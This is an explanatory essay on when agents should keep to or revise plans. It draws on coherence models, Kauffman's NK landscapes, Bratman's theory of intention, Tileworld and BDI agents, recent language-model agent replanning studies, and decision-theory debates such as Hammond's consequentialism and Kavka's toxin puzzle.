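where a(i) is the activation of unit i and w(i, j) is the weight of the link between i and j. Positive input raises the unit's activation and negative input lowers it. When the activations stop changing, the program accepts the units above zero.

In the courier's case, both goals gain activation at first. The delivery gains more, so the north bridge becomes more active than the south bridge and pushes the south bridge's activation below zero. This in turn lowers the lunch's activation. The method is fast, but a network can settle on a division that isn't the most coherent one.

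One objection is that a coherent plan may be a bad one. A burglar's plans to watch a house, borrow a van and sell the silver all support one another and serve his goal. False beliefs can also fit together well, so if the courier wrongly thinks the north bridge is open, the network will still select that route. A defender can add elements to the network, such as evidence about the bridge or the burglar's wish to stay out of prison. But then the result depends on which elements someone includes and how much weight each has. If the delivery had no priority of its own, the south bridge and lunch would win by 10 to 9. In *How to Make Decisions*, Thagard (2001) wants a theory of practical reasoning to help students with choices such as which university to attend or whether to marry, but people may be quite unsure of their priorities in such cases.

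The theory also has trouble with backup plans. In the courier's network, the two bridges compete, so the program accepts one and rejects the other. It can recommend "north if open, otherwise south" only if someone has entered that conditional plan as a separate option.

### How interdependence makes plans harder to change

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model shows how interdependence affects the search for a better plan. Kauffman and Johnsen (1991), in *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos*, apply it to organisms with N genes, where each gene's contribution to fitness depends on K others. For a plan, N is the number of parts, and each part has two possible settings.

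Each part's contribution depends on its own setting and the settings of K other parts. For every combination of these settings, the model draws a random number between 0 and 1 as the contribution. A plan's value is the average of its N contributions. A local peak is a plan that no change to a single part can improve.

If K is 0, each part has a better setting regardless of how the others are set, so there is only one peak, and someone who improves one part at a time will reach it. Gerrits and Marks (2014), in *The evolution of Wright's (1932) adaptive field to contemporary interpretations and uses*, describe this landscape as having one smooth peak and becoming rugged when N and K are large. Altenberg (1996), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, notes that rugged landscapes have multiple domains of attraction, so the peak that a search reaches depends on where it starts.

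At the other extreme, K is N − 1 and every part depends on all the others. Any change then replaces all N contributions with new random numbers, so the values of the 2ᴺ possible plans are independent of one another. Each plan has N neighbors that differ from it in one part. It is a peak if it has the highest value in this group of N + 1, and the chance of that is 1/(N + 1). The expected number of peaks is therefore

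2ᴺ / (N + 1).

For ten parts, this is 1,024/11, or about 93.

Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a general theory of adaptive walks on rugged landscapes*, calculated how many peaks such landscapes have and how long a search takes to reach one. A search on a fully interdependent landscape is short because each improvement halves, on average, the proportion of plans that are still better. With ten parts, the search usually gets stuck after two or three improvements.

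In the fully interdependent model, peaks also get lower as the number of parts grows. They average about 0.64 with ten parts and 0.57 with a hundred, while a random plan averages 0.5. Changing one part replaces the good contributions along with the bad, so it is hard to collect many good ones. Kauffman called this a complexity catastrophe, and *Avoiding Complexity Catastrophe in Coevolutionary Pockets* asks whether business firms suffer from it too.

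Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, used a model of this kind to simulate organizations in changing environments. An organization's original form had a lasting effect on its later form because it influenced which peak the organization found. When the environment changed, tightly coupled organizations, whose attributes interacted strongly, failed at high rates. Those that managed a successful "reorientation", a change of many attributes together, were much more likely to survive. Survival was not linked to reorientation among loosely coupled organizations, which could adapt through small changes.

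The NK model suggests why. If no part's value depends on the others (K = 0) and new circumstances affect one part, the other parts are still as good as they were, and a single change is enough to adapt. If every part depends on every other, the best plan in the new circumstances may differ from the old one in many parts, and changing only some of those parts may make the plan worse.

Simulations like Levinthal's show how tight coupling can make organizations fail, but they don't measure how often this happens in real firms. The difficulty also depends on the planner searching mostly by small changes, without knowing how the parts interact. The manager of the courier company can compare all four of her options on paper. If each part has two options, a computer could compare all 1,024 plans with ten parts, but with fifty parts there are more than a thousand trillion plans.

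### Dividing a plan into modules

In a modular plan, parts are divided into groups and interact strongly within their own group but little or not at all with parts in other groups. This keeps some of the benefits of interaction while making the plan easier to improve. The next table shows the NK model applied to ten parts, where each part depends on every other part in its group and on none outside it.

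| Arrangement of ten parts | K | Expected peaks | Average value of the best plan | Combinations to check to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate parts | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Five groups of two | 1 | 4.2 | 0.71 | 20 |
| Two groups of five | 4 | 28 | 0.76 | 64 |
| One group of ten | 9 | 93 | 0.78 | 1,024 |

Interaction raises the value of the best plan because it creates more distinct combinations, some of which turn out very well. With two groups of five, the best plan is almost as good as with one group of ten, but finding it takes only 64 checks, 32 for each group. If circumstances change for one group, the planner has to search only that group again.

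Modules also limit how much work an interruption can undo. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have a thousand parts each. When either stops to answer the phone, whatever he is assembling falls apart. Tempus assembles each watch in one go. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten units into a larger one, and joins ten larger units to make a watch. If they have a 1% chance of being interrupted each time they add a piece, Hora has to add about 1,200 pieces on average to finish a watch, and Tempus about 2.3 million.

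To get these benefits, a designer has to put the boundaries where interactions are weak, and may not know where that is. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Bounded Rationality and the Search for Organizational Architecture*, therefore treat an organization's structure as something it has to search for. In the courier company, a boundary between vehicles and premises would be a mistake. If one manager is responsible for vehicles and another for premises, and each judges a change only by what that change would do by itself, the first will reject the bikes and the second will reject the central depot. The company will find the better plan only if someone considers the two decisions together.

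## When should an agent keep to its plan, and when revise it?

The best plan at eight o'clock may no longer be the best by ten. An agent that reconsiders its plan may find a better one, but reconsidering takes time and can disrupt arrangements that depend on the old plan.

Suppose a courier with ten stops spends three minutes at each one checking whether her route is still the best, which takes half an hour a day. If the checks save her ten minutes a day on average, she loses twenty minutes overall. On a day when roadworks have closed several streets, the same half hour might save her an hour.

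To decide well at each stop whether to rethink the route, she would have to estimate how likely she is to find a better one and how much time it would save. By then she would have done much of the rethinking, so she needs a way to decide when to rethink that takes almost no thought.

### Habits of not reconsidering

According to Bratman, people rely on habits to settle when to reconsider a plan. In his 1987 book, an intention is more stable the less a person tends to reconsider it. Some people reconsider a plan whenever things differ slightly from what they expected, and others only after something as drastic as an earthquake. In his example, someone who plans to go to the library hears of a smog alert. If she is always alert to danger, she is likely to reconsider. This may protect her, but it may also make her fearful in a way that harms her long-term interests.

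Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, sets out three considerations that Bratman gives in favor of stability. The first is a snowball effect, in which acting on an intention often makes it more sensible to continue. When the courier is halfway to the north bridge, she is farther from the south bridge than when she set out, and the customer may already be waiting. The second is that reconsidering takes effort, including the effort of rethinking other plans that were settled along with this one. The third is that people with limited time have to rely on general habits, which serve them better if they favor leaving plans alone.

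On this account, a habit is reasonable if it serves the person well in the long run, and not reconsidering a plan in a particular case is reasonable if it comes from a reasonable habit. Someone can therefore be reasonable in keeping to a plan even if she would have done better to reconsider it. Suppose the courier ignores a radio report of light traffic to the south, as she usually does, and so misses a chance to save five minutes. She has made no mistake if following up every such report would take more time than it saved.

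### Planning for unstable surroundings

According to Makowski, Bratman pays too little attention to surroundings that change often. Bratman assumes for simplicity that people give up an intention only by reconsidering it, though he notes that in an earthquake he might abandon his plan to play bridge without reconsidering it. Makowski replies that smaller disruptions of this kind are common in travel, business and politics. He proposes a further norm, planning plasticity, which requires agents to be ready to modify their plans in light of new information about their surroundings.

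Plasticity requires two kinds of preparation. The planner should deliberately leave some of the means open, an idea that Makowski takes from the Polish philosopher Tadeusz Kotarbiński. She should also know roughly what could replace the steps, the means or even the goal. In one of Makowski's examples, a traveler planning a holiday in Japan learns that a tsunami has flooded the area he meant to visit. The trip was part of a larger plan to see Asia, so he starts planning a visit to Singapore instead.

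Makowski's opposite example is Mark, a businessman who is preparing to merge his company with another. Mark considers only the merger. He reorganizes his staff and pays for advertising, and then the other company withdraws because it has found a better opportunity. Makowski takes this to show a danger in the snowball effect. Each step Mark took made it seem more sensible to go on, but also added to his losses when the merger fell through.

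Plasticity seems to conflict with Bratman's later view that people govern their lives partly by keeping their intentions stable over time. Makowski answers that Bratman makes an exception when people have conclusive reasons to change their intentions, and that unstable surroundings often provide such reasons. People who respond sensibly to a changing world don't govern themselves any less.

Plasticity may not be a separate norm. Bratman already allows for partial plans and for people who reconsider at the slightest surprise, and the traveler who turns to Singapore seems to have reconsidered his trip to Japan. Mark may have had bad habits of reconsideration, or been unlucky. Still, Makowski is right that the best degree of stability depends on the surroundings as well as the planner's psychology, though his norm doesn't specify how much flexibility a given rate of change calls for.

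### A filter and an override

In their 1988 paper, Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. The agent finds new options by looking for means to the ends it has already adopted and by noticing opportunities as they arise. A compatibility filter then checks whether the agent could pursue each option along with its existing plans. The agent weighs the compatible options against one another and normally discards the incompatible ones.

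An agent with only this filter could never drop a plan for something better. The design therefore includes an override, which looks for signs that an incompatible option may be important enough to consider anyway. If it finds such signs, the agent deliberates about the option and may change its plan.

For example, the courier has promised to deliver a parcel across the river by noon. At eleven, the dispatcher offers her a job on the west bank that would make her late. Her rule is to consider a job only if it pays more than $100, so she refuses without thinking if this one pays $15 but considers it if it pays $200. She may still refuse the $200 job, because the rule only determines whether she considers it.

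Both checks have to be quick, or the agent would save nothing by using them. Quick checks make mistakes, so an incompatible option can lead to four outcomes.

| Does the override let the option through? | Would deliberating lead to a worthwhile change of plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent changes to a better plan |
| Yes | No | The agent wastes time deliberating |
| No | Yes | The agent misses a better plan |
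| No | No | The agent saves time |

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it stops to deliberate about an option incompatible with its plan, and bold when it doesn't. The more sensitive the override that triggers this deliberation, the more often the agent is cautious. How sensitive it should be depends on how often important options come up and how long deliberation takes.

Bratman's theory also influenced belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems, which are programs that keep separate records of facts about their surroundings, possible goals, and the goals and plans they have adopted. Georgeff and Lansky described an early example, the Procedural Reasoning System, in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987). A typical BDI system updates its facts, adopts a goal, picks a ready-made plan from a library, carries out a step and repeats the cycle.

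*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff 1991) distinguishes three degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. Such a courier would keep trying to deliver a parcel that had burned in a warehouse fire. A single-minded agent also gives up when it believes success is impossible. An open-minded agent also gives up when it no longer has the goal, for example because the customer has canceled the order. These strategies concern when to drop an end, so even a blindly committed courier could change her route.

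### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world built to test when boldness helps, in which researchers could control the rate of change. A robot moves around a grid of tiles, obstacles and holes, and earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes are worth different amounts, and objects appear and disappear while the robot is thinking and acting. The robot used the filter and override, so while working on one hole, it considered another only if that hole was worth more by a set margin. Raising the margin made the robot bolder. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best setting to depend on the environment.

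In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff tested this idea in a simplified Tileworld. Their boldest agent carried out its whole plan before planning again, and their most cautious one replanned after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed and how long planning took, and scored each agent by the share of available points it collected.

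Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed when a hole had disappeared and could take advantage of new ones. Caution helped less when planning took longer, so the rate of change at which the better strategy switched depended on planning time.

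A simple model shows how the switch depends on the cost of planning. Suppose a plan has n steps, and planning takes as long as c steps. At each step there is a small probability q that something makes the rest of the plan useless. An agent that replans every k steps spends c/k of a step on planning for each step it takes. After a change, it carries on uselessly for k/2 steps on average before it next plans. Its loss per step is therefore roughly

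c/k + qk/2.

A fully bold agent plans once per plan, so k = n. A fully cautious one plans before every step, so k = 1. Their losses are equal when

q = 2c/n.

If a plan has 20 steps and planning takes a tenth as long as a step, the switch between keeping the plan and revising it comes at one change per hundred steps. If planning takes twice that long, the switch comes at one change per fifty steps.

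| How often a change ruins the plan | Loss if the agent plans every 20 steps | Every 5 steps | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 steps | 1.5% | 2.3% | 10.1% |
| Once in 100 steps | 10.5% | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| Once in 50 steps | 20.5% | 7.0% | 11.0% |

At the rate where the two extremes are equally good, an agent that replans every five steps loses less than half as much as it would at either extreme. The best interval is √(2c/q) steps, so an agent should plan twice as often if its surroundings change four times as fast. The model assumes that two changes seldom occur between rounds of planning, and that the agent always notices a change when it plans.

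An agent that can easily detect changes can avoid most of both losses by replanning only when something relevant has happened. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that replanned when their target hole disappeared or a nearer one appeared, and these did better than agents that kept to their plans blindly. Shakey's triangle tables served a similar purpose, but they wouldn't have revealed an opportunity such as a nearer hole.

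### Do people keep to their plans?

In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared people with a model that only maximizes expected reward, using navigation games with two equally desirable destinations. The model recalculates the best move at every step, so it switches destinations if a disturbance pushes it closer to the other one.

A conference abstract by the same group, *Intention beyond Desire*, lists four signs of commitment that appeared only in humans. People kept to a plan despite setbacks, avoided paths that would tempt them to replan, gradually committed to one plan, and planned what to do next before finishing what they were doing.

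Avoiding tempting paths is especially hard to explain as reward maximization. For an agent that can recalculate without effort, a path that keeps both destinations available is never worse than an equally short path to only one. But a person who gets tired of choosing, or who wants others to be able to predict where she is going, has a reason to rule out one destination early. These reasons are close to Bratman's two reasons for planning.

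The experiments give stronger evidence that people commit to a plan than that they benefit from doing so. When a setback leaves someone nearer the other destination, continuing to the first one takes extra steps. The model that people are compared with is not penalized for computation, so the comparison can't show whether their habit would beat constant recalculation if the effort of thinking counted against both. People may also persist for reasons other than saving thought. Chu and Schulz found in 2022 that children aged four to six and adults, faced with two valuable moral goals, tended to keep to the one they had chosen even when it became burdensome. Loyalty to a cause could explain this.

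### How often should a language-model agent plan?

For a language-model agent, planning takes time and money because the model has to generate more text. Many agents reason before every action, which makes them cautious in the Tileworld sense.

In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), Paglieri and colleagues found that planning before every action used a lot of computation and made agents perform worse on long tasks, while never planning also limited them. Constant planning probably does harm because each new plan may set a different direction from the last, so the agent never finishes what it starts. The researchers therefore trained models to decide when to plan. In Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials and makes tools, the trained agents reached more complex objectives. When an agent plans, the prompts require a brief plan followed by exactly one action. The agent can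 then keep the plan for later steps while choosing each action as it goes.

Replanning can also take long enough to delay action. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, studied simulated robots controlled by language models. Every request for a new plan includes a record of what has happened so far, which grows as the robot works and as other robots add messages. In an indoor navigation task, a system without their controls succeeded in all 30 trials, so the success rate alone would not have shown that 85.5% of its requests for a new plan missed a 2.5-second deadline.

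When something happens that would normally prompt replanning, the BRACE controller allows it only if at least δ steps have passed since the last replanning request and at least ω steps since the plan last changed. Repeated failures can override both limits. BRACE also works with a program that cuts less useful material from the record before the planner reads it.

With both the controller and the shortened record in place, missed deadlines in the navigation task fell to 4.7%. Most of this improvement came from shortening the record from about 235 tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) to about 20. The shortened record produced a similar drop even without the controller, so the result is weak evidence about whether waiting between revisions helps.

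Liu and colleagues also compared replanning with not replanning at all, and the answer depended on the task.

| Task | Without replanning | Replanning without BRACE | Replanning with BRACE and a shortened record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated navigation, second test | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Simulated robots passing a shoe, harder version | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Real robot arm picking up fruit | 8% | 24% | 40% |
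| Real robot arm pushing an object | 0% | 12% | 32% |

In the second navigation test, the robots replanned about four and a half times per trial and gained nothing from it. On the real arm, replanning clearly helped, and the arm did better with BRACE, when it replanned less often. When picking up fruit, it replanned 3.4 times per attempt without BRACE and 1.9 times with it. Replanning less often may have helped, but the shorter record also made each revision faster, and an arm that succeeds sooner needs to replan less.

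### Planning on guesses

An agent may also have to revise its plan because it didn't know enough when it made it. It can either plan only as far as its knowledge allows, or guess what it doesn't know and correct the plan when a guess turns out wrong. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls the first approach conservative and the second aggressive.

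In the main test, a model has to collect a coin in a building with nine rooms. It is told which room it is in and which room contains the coin, but not how the rooms connect. A conservative agent plans a move into an unexplored room, looks around and plans again. An aggressive agent guesses the layout, plans the whole route and replans only when the simulator rejects a move. In some runs, the aggressive agents received hints, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases.

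Three models each attempted 100 problems, and almost every run ended with the coin. The next table gives the average number of failed attempts per problem (attempts that ended in a rejected move) and the average number of calls to the model.

| Model | Conservative | Aggressive, no hints | Aggressive, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.03 failures, 4.23 calls | 3.10 failures, 4.09 calls | 1.47 failures, 2.47 calls |
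| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.09 failures, 4.43 calls | 2.69 failures, 3.68 calls | 1.51 failures, 2.51 calls |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 failures, 4.45 calls | 2.61 failures, 3.61 calls | 1.62 failures, 2.62 calls |

Without hints, the aggressive agents saved less than one call per problem and failed about three more times. With hints, they saved about 40% of the calls and still failed about one and a half times per problem.

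The better approach depends on how bad a failure is compared with an extra call. With hints, a conservative DeepSeek agent makes 1.76 more calls than an aggressive one and has 1.44 fewer failures, so it is the better choice if a failure is more than about 1.2 times as bad as an extra call. For the other two models, the threshold is between 1.1 and 1.4. Without hints, a conservative agent is better even if a failure is only a third as bad as an extra call. Failures could matter more in a laboratory, where a wrong step might ruin a sample, than in the simulator, where a rejected move leaves the agent where it was.

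A mixed strategy started aggressively and became conservative after a certain number of failures. With hints, it cut the aggressive agents' failures by about a third, to just over one per problem, and needed only 0.2 to 0.4 more calls.

The savings from guessing probably depend on how good the hints are. Huang and colleagues calculated the hints from the test problems themselves, so the hints were as accurate as they could be. The conservative agents got no hints, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of having the information from the value of planning on it.

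Even with accurate hints, there were signs of trouble in a second version of the test, where the models wrote a formal description of the building and a classical planner worked out the route. The models treated likely connections almost as facts. With hints, Gemini's plans contradicted something it already knew 0.79 times per problem, compared with 0.47 without them. Sometimes it put a likely connection back after observing that the connection wasn't there. An agent that does this has not really revised its plan, because the new plan relies on the same mistake.

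The results were more mixed in a household task based on the ALFWorld benchmark, where an agent must find an object in one of five rooms and move it to another. When the models wrote the plans themselves, the pattern was the same. Qwen's conservative agent averaged 0.14 failures and 5.89 calls, while its aggressive agent averaged 2.67 failures and 3.67 calls. But caution about unobserved facts doesn't help much if the agent can't describe the observed ones correctly. When the models wrote formal descriptions instead of plans, success ranged from 26% to 75% across DeepSeek and Qwen, and the conservative versions failed more often per problem than the aggressive ones.

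When mistakes are hard to undo, an agent can also examine its plan before it acts. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting an important file. Its agent checks each new plan for three common faults: failing to check an answer against every condition, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources too superficially. If progress stalls, it replans and checks again. On GAIA, a test of research and tool use, it solved 58.2% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 59.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than the methods that reflected only after failing. The gain came from checking and replanning together, so these scores don't show how much each contributed.

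### Are revised plans better plans?

A revised plan can work better than the original even if it doesn't look better. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. The agent first wrote a plan of high-level steps, then tried to carry out each one by clicking, typing and following links. If it repeatedly failed at a step, it could replan once, either continuing from the last successful step or starting again.

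The researchers compared the agents' plans with plans based on human experts' annotations. For their main model, GPT-5 nano, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart in the agents' plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% after replanning when the plans were in ordinary English, and from 67.7% to 59.0% when they were in a formal planning language. Yet agents completed a larger share of the steps in their revised plans and succeeded at more tasks.

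A likely explanation is that the agent had seen some of the website by then. Its first plan might have relied on a filter or menu that didn't exist, while the second could use the ones the site had. The human plan is also only one way to do the task, so a different plan can still be good.

The agents' plans may have become less like the human plans partly because of how the agents replanned. An agent that judged its old plan worth saving was instructed to list only the remaining steps. A plan that correctly left out finished work would seem to lack some of the human steps. In the formal plans, the share of missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%.

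The gain in success is also hard to attribute to better plans alone, because an agent that replans gets another try. The scores are approximate too, because a language model judged whether steps and tasks were complete. When the researchers checked 50 steps and 50 tasks by hand, they agreed with the model on 41 of the steps and 43 of the tasks.

The experiments also show that a better plan may achieve little by itself. When Aghzal and colleagues gave GPT-5 nano the human plans, it completed only 38.5% of them. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and in a tenth of its failures it repeated the same action more than three times. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with the same plans, and Gemini gained very little from replanning. All three were inexpensive models from 2025, so stronger ones may do better. But an agent that keeps clicking a button that doesn't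 work needs to notice the failure before a new plan can help.

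## Is acting on plans a form of consequentialism?

An agent who keeps to her plan will sometimes pass up something better. Often she won't notice, because checking at every step would take too much effort. But with some plans, the agent reaches a step and can see that she would do better from then on by skipping it. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether she can rationally take the step anyway because it is part of a good plan.

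Philosophers disagree about what a planner should judge by its consequences: each act as she comes to it, the whole plan, or the habits that keep her to her plans. This disagreement is not about moral consequentialism. Someone can plan to keep a promise because she thinks she ought to keep it whatever the results, and her plan will still have steps and means.

### Hammond's principle

The economist Peter Hammond (1988) formalizes consequentialism about choice in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*. He represents a decision as a tree in which either the agent or chance determines the path at each branching point, and the tips of the branches are consequences. He makes two main demands. First, only the available consequences matter, so two trees that offer the same consequences must yield the same results, however differently they branch. Second, the agent must be consistent,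 choosing at each point as she would if the rest of the tree were her whole problem. Together, these demands imply that her choice at any point depends only on the consequences still available from there.

From these demands Hammond derives the independence axiom, a much-disputed part of decision theory. If an agent prefers A to B, the axiom requires her also to prefer

pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C,

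where the first expression stands for a chance p of getting A and otherwise C, and the second for the same chance of getting B and otherwise C.

Suppose a courier is waiting to hear about a job that has a 25% chance of going ahead. If it does, she can take either a flat fee of $30 or a fee of $45 paid only if she arrives on time, which she does four times in five. If she chooses after the job is confirmed, she prefers the sure $30. If she must choose beforehand, her options are a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The two chances seem similar to her, so she prefers the $45.

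Each preference seems natural by itself, but Hammond's demands rule out the combination. If she waits until the job goes ahead, consistency requires her to take the $30, just as she would if the job had been certain all along. But she has the same two prospects whether she chooses beforehand or waits, and only the available consequences matter, so she must choose the $30 beforehand as well. Hammond proves that if her choices also vary smoothly with the probabilities, she must maximize expected utility.

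The proof requires much more than it first seems to. According to a forum summary of *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* that an AI model, Claude Opus 5, wrote and Hammond reportedly praised, the rule for choosing has to apply to every possible finite tree and always accept at least one option. A commenter on the summary objects that the theorem shows only that someone can describe the agent's behavior as if she had a complete ranking of her options, not that she ought to have one when she starts deliberating.

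Whether acting on plans is consequentialist also depends partly on what counts as a consequence. On Hammond's approach, anything that ought to affect the decision, such as regret or money already spent, must be included in the description of the consequences. If the courier would regret turning down a sure $30 and ending up with nothing, that outcome differs from ending up with nothing without that regret, and her two preferences no longer conflict. This protects the principle from many counterexamples, but the principle forbids less as theorists add more to the consequences.

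### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

At four o'clock, a courier has one parcel left, which is due by five. She can take the river road, which takes thirty minutes and passes a café where her friends meet, or the ring road, which takes fifty minutes and passes nothing of interest. She knows that if she sees her friends on the way, her preferences will change and she will want to stop, which would make the parcel late.

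| Course | Her ranking at the depot | Her ranking at the café |
|---|---|---|
| River road, driving past the café | Best | Middle |
| Ring road | Middle | Worst |
| River road, stopping at the café | Worst | Best |

A myopic chooser picks whatever course looks best now, without asking whether she will follow it through. She sets off along the river road intending to drive past, but she stops, which is the outcome she ranked worst at the depot.

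A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want at each later point and works backward. She realizes that if she took the river road, she would stop at the café and be late. So she takes the ring road and delivers the parcel ten minutes before the deadline.

Edward McClennen defended a third way of choosing in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best as a whole and keeps to it. A resolute courier takes the river road and drives past the café, although at that moment she would rather stop. As Bratman reports it, McClennen recommends keeping to a plan only when both the earlier and the later self can expect to benefit from the policy. Both can here, because even at the café the courier would rather be driving past than be out on the ring road, where she would be if she couldn't trust herself.

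Resolute choice breaks Hammond's second demand. A courier outside the café with no plan would stop, but the resolute courier, with the same options and wishes, drives on because of what she decided earlier. She could likewise decide on the $45 fee before the job is certain and keep to that decision afterward, so Hammond's argument gives her no reason to change her preferences. *On The Independence Axiom* makes a broader case for giving up the axiom. It compares the axiom to Euclid's fifth postulate, which geometers eventually learned to do without, and argues that an agent without it can still make consistent choices.

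The resolute courier may not be acting against her preferences. If she drives past the café, perhaps her decision at the depot changed what she wanted most, and the ranking in the table's last column is wrong. A well-known puzzle avoids this complication because the person's preferences never change.

### The toxin puzzle

In Kavka's (1983) *The Toxin Puzzle*, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. You are free to change your mind and keep the money without drinking.

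Most people would put up with a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon, drinking can't affect the payment.

| | The money is in the account | The money is not in the account |
|---|---|---|
| You drink | Rich, and ill for a day | Ill for a day |
| You don't drink | Rich and well | Well |

Not drinking is better whether or not you get the money, and you know this at midnight. If you plan to collect the money and then change your mind, you don't intend to drink. Kavka points out that, at most, you intend to form that intention. The contract forbids giving yourself a new reason to drink, for example by hiring someone to kill you if you don't. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts.

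Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, and not commands a person can give herself at will. In his toxin puzzle, a million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it, and only a reason to drink it could support the intention. Beliefs work in a similar way, since a person can't believe something just because someone offers to pay her for it. Rudy-Hiller (2019) notes in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers mostly agree that the puzzle reveals some constraint on forming intentions but disagree about what it is.

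In McClennen's slightly modified version of the test, the scanner also checks whether you would carry out the intention, so nobody can win by sincerely intending to drink and then deciding not to. A myopic chooser, who counts on changing her mind, gets nothing. A sophisticated chooser predicts that she won't drink, so she also gets nothing, and she has no second-best option like the ring road. A resolute chooser intends to drink, collects the money, and drinks.

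### Gauthier's case for drinking

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that keeping to such a plan can be rational. His main example in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) is an exchange of help. Suppose a courier asks a colleague to cover her round on Monday and offers to cover his on Friday. He will agree only if he is convinced she means it. By Friday she has had his help. Suppose also that nobody would hold it against her if she stayed at home.

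An objector might say that it is irrational for the courier to help on Friday, but that she should convince herself it is rational so that she can make the offer sincerely. On this view, a rational person may have reason to make herself irrational. Gauthier finds this odd and traces it to a mistaken parallel with belief. Whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at it, so a belief can benefit someone and still be false. The objector assumes that actions also have an independent standard, namely whether they are part of the best life available from that moment. Gauthier denies this. He judges ways of deliberating by their whole effect on how well a person's life goes, including the opportunities they open up, and counts an action as rational if a rational way of deliberating leads to it. A courier who will reliably return the favor gets her Monday off, so her way of deliberating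 is better, and it is rational for her to work on Friday.

Gauthier argues that a person should honor an assurance if, when the time comes, she expects honoring it to leave her better off than if she had never given it. He doesn't think she should keep every commitment. In one of his examples, someone promises to meet a friend tomorrow come what may, forgetting an interview that matters far more. But she should keep some commitments that were unwise to make. Someone who offers $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50 has made a poor offer, but if he felt free not to pay whenever his offer turned out to be too high, nobody would deal with him.

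The same test applies to the toxin. Suppose you would pay $1,000 to avoid the illness. Drinking leaves you $999,000 better off than if you had never formed the intention, so you should drink. If the bank failed overnight and you lost the million, drinking would leave you $1,000 worse off than if you had never formed the intention, and you would be free not to drink. Threats often fail the test. Suppose a courier threatens to resign unless she gets Fridays off, and the dispatcher refuses. Resigning would now leave her worse off than if she had said nothing. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier holds that it is never rational to act on an intention in such a case, or to form one if you expect this result.

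Gauthier's test compares drinking the toxin with never having formed the intention to drink it, but by the afternoon you can't change whether you formed it, and you can still leave the vial on the table. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that Gauthier fails to show that the rationality of an intention carries over to the act. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, also criticizes the link that Gauthier and McClennen draw between the two. Everyone agrees that the billionaire rewards resolute people, so the fact that they end up richer doesn't settle the matter. The dispute is over Gauthier's claim that single actions have no standard of rationality of their own. If they do have one, the disposition he describes is profitable but leads people to act irrationally.

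### Bratman's test of later regret

Bratman thinks you shouldn't drink the toxin. He argued in 1992 that if you deliberate in the afternoon, you should compare the prospects that are still open, which are a painless afternoon and a painful one. But he doesn't want to side with the sophisticated chooser in every case, because people can often reasonably stick to a resolution when they are tempted.

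*Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 2009) separates toxin cases from temptation cases by asking how the person would look back on her choice. As MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes state the test, you would be glad at the plan's end if you had kept to it, and you would regret abandoning it.

| Plan | Looking back after keeping to it | Looking back after abandoning it | Does the test support keeping to it? |
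|---|---|---|---|
| Drive past the café | Glad the parcel arrived on time | Sorry it was late | Yes |
| Drink the toxin | Sorry to have been ill for nothing | Glad to be rich and well | No |

Since you can foresee this at midnight, the regret test does not support a plan to drink. The lecture notes contrast the test with strong resolution, on which a person follows the ranking she had when she made her plan. Strong resolution makes her seem like a machine locked into that plan, whereas the regret test still gives her some choice when she acts.

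The test gives attractive verdicts, but they depend on when the person looks back. A courier who stops at the café may regret it that evening and be glad of it a year later, when one of the friends she met there offers her a better job. Choices can also shape the attitude used to judge them. Someone who keeps giving in may stop caring about punctuality and so no longer regret being late.

Edward Hinchman raised a counterexample to Bratman's condition in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) and proposed that commitment rests on trust between a person's earlier and later selves. On his view, looking back matters because it shows whether the acting self was right to trust the self that made the plan. He adds in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (2017) that Bratman later based the regret test on his broader account of when an attitude speaks for the whole person.

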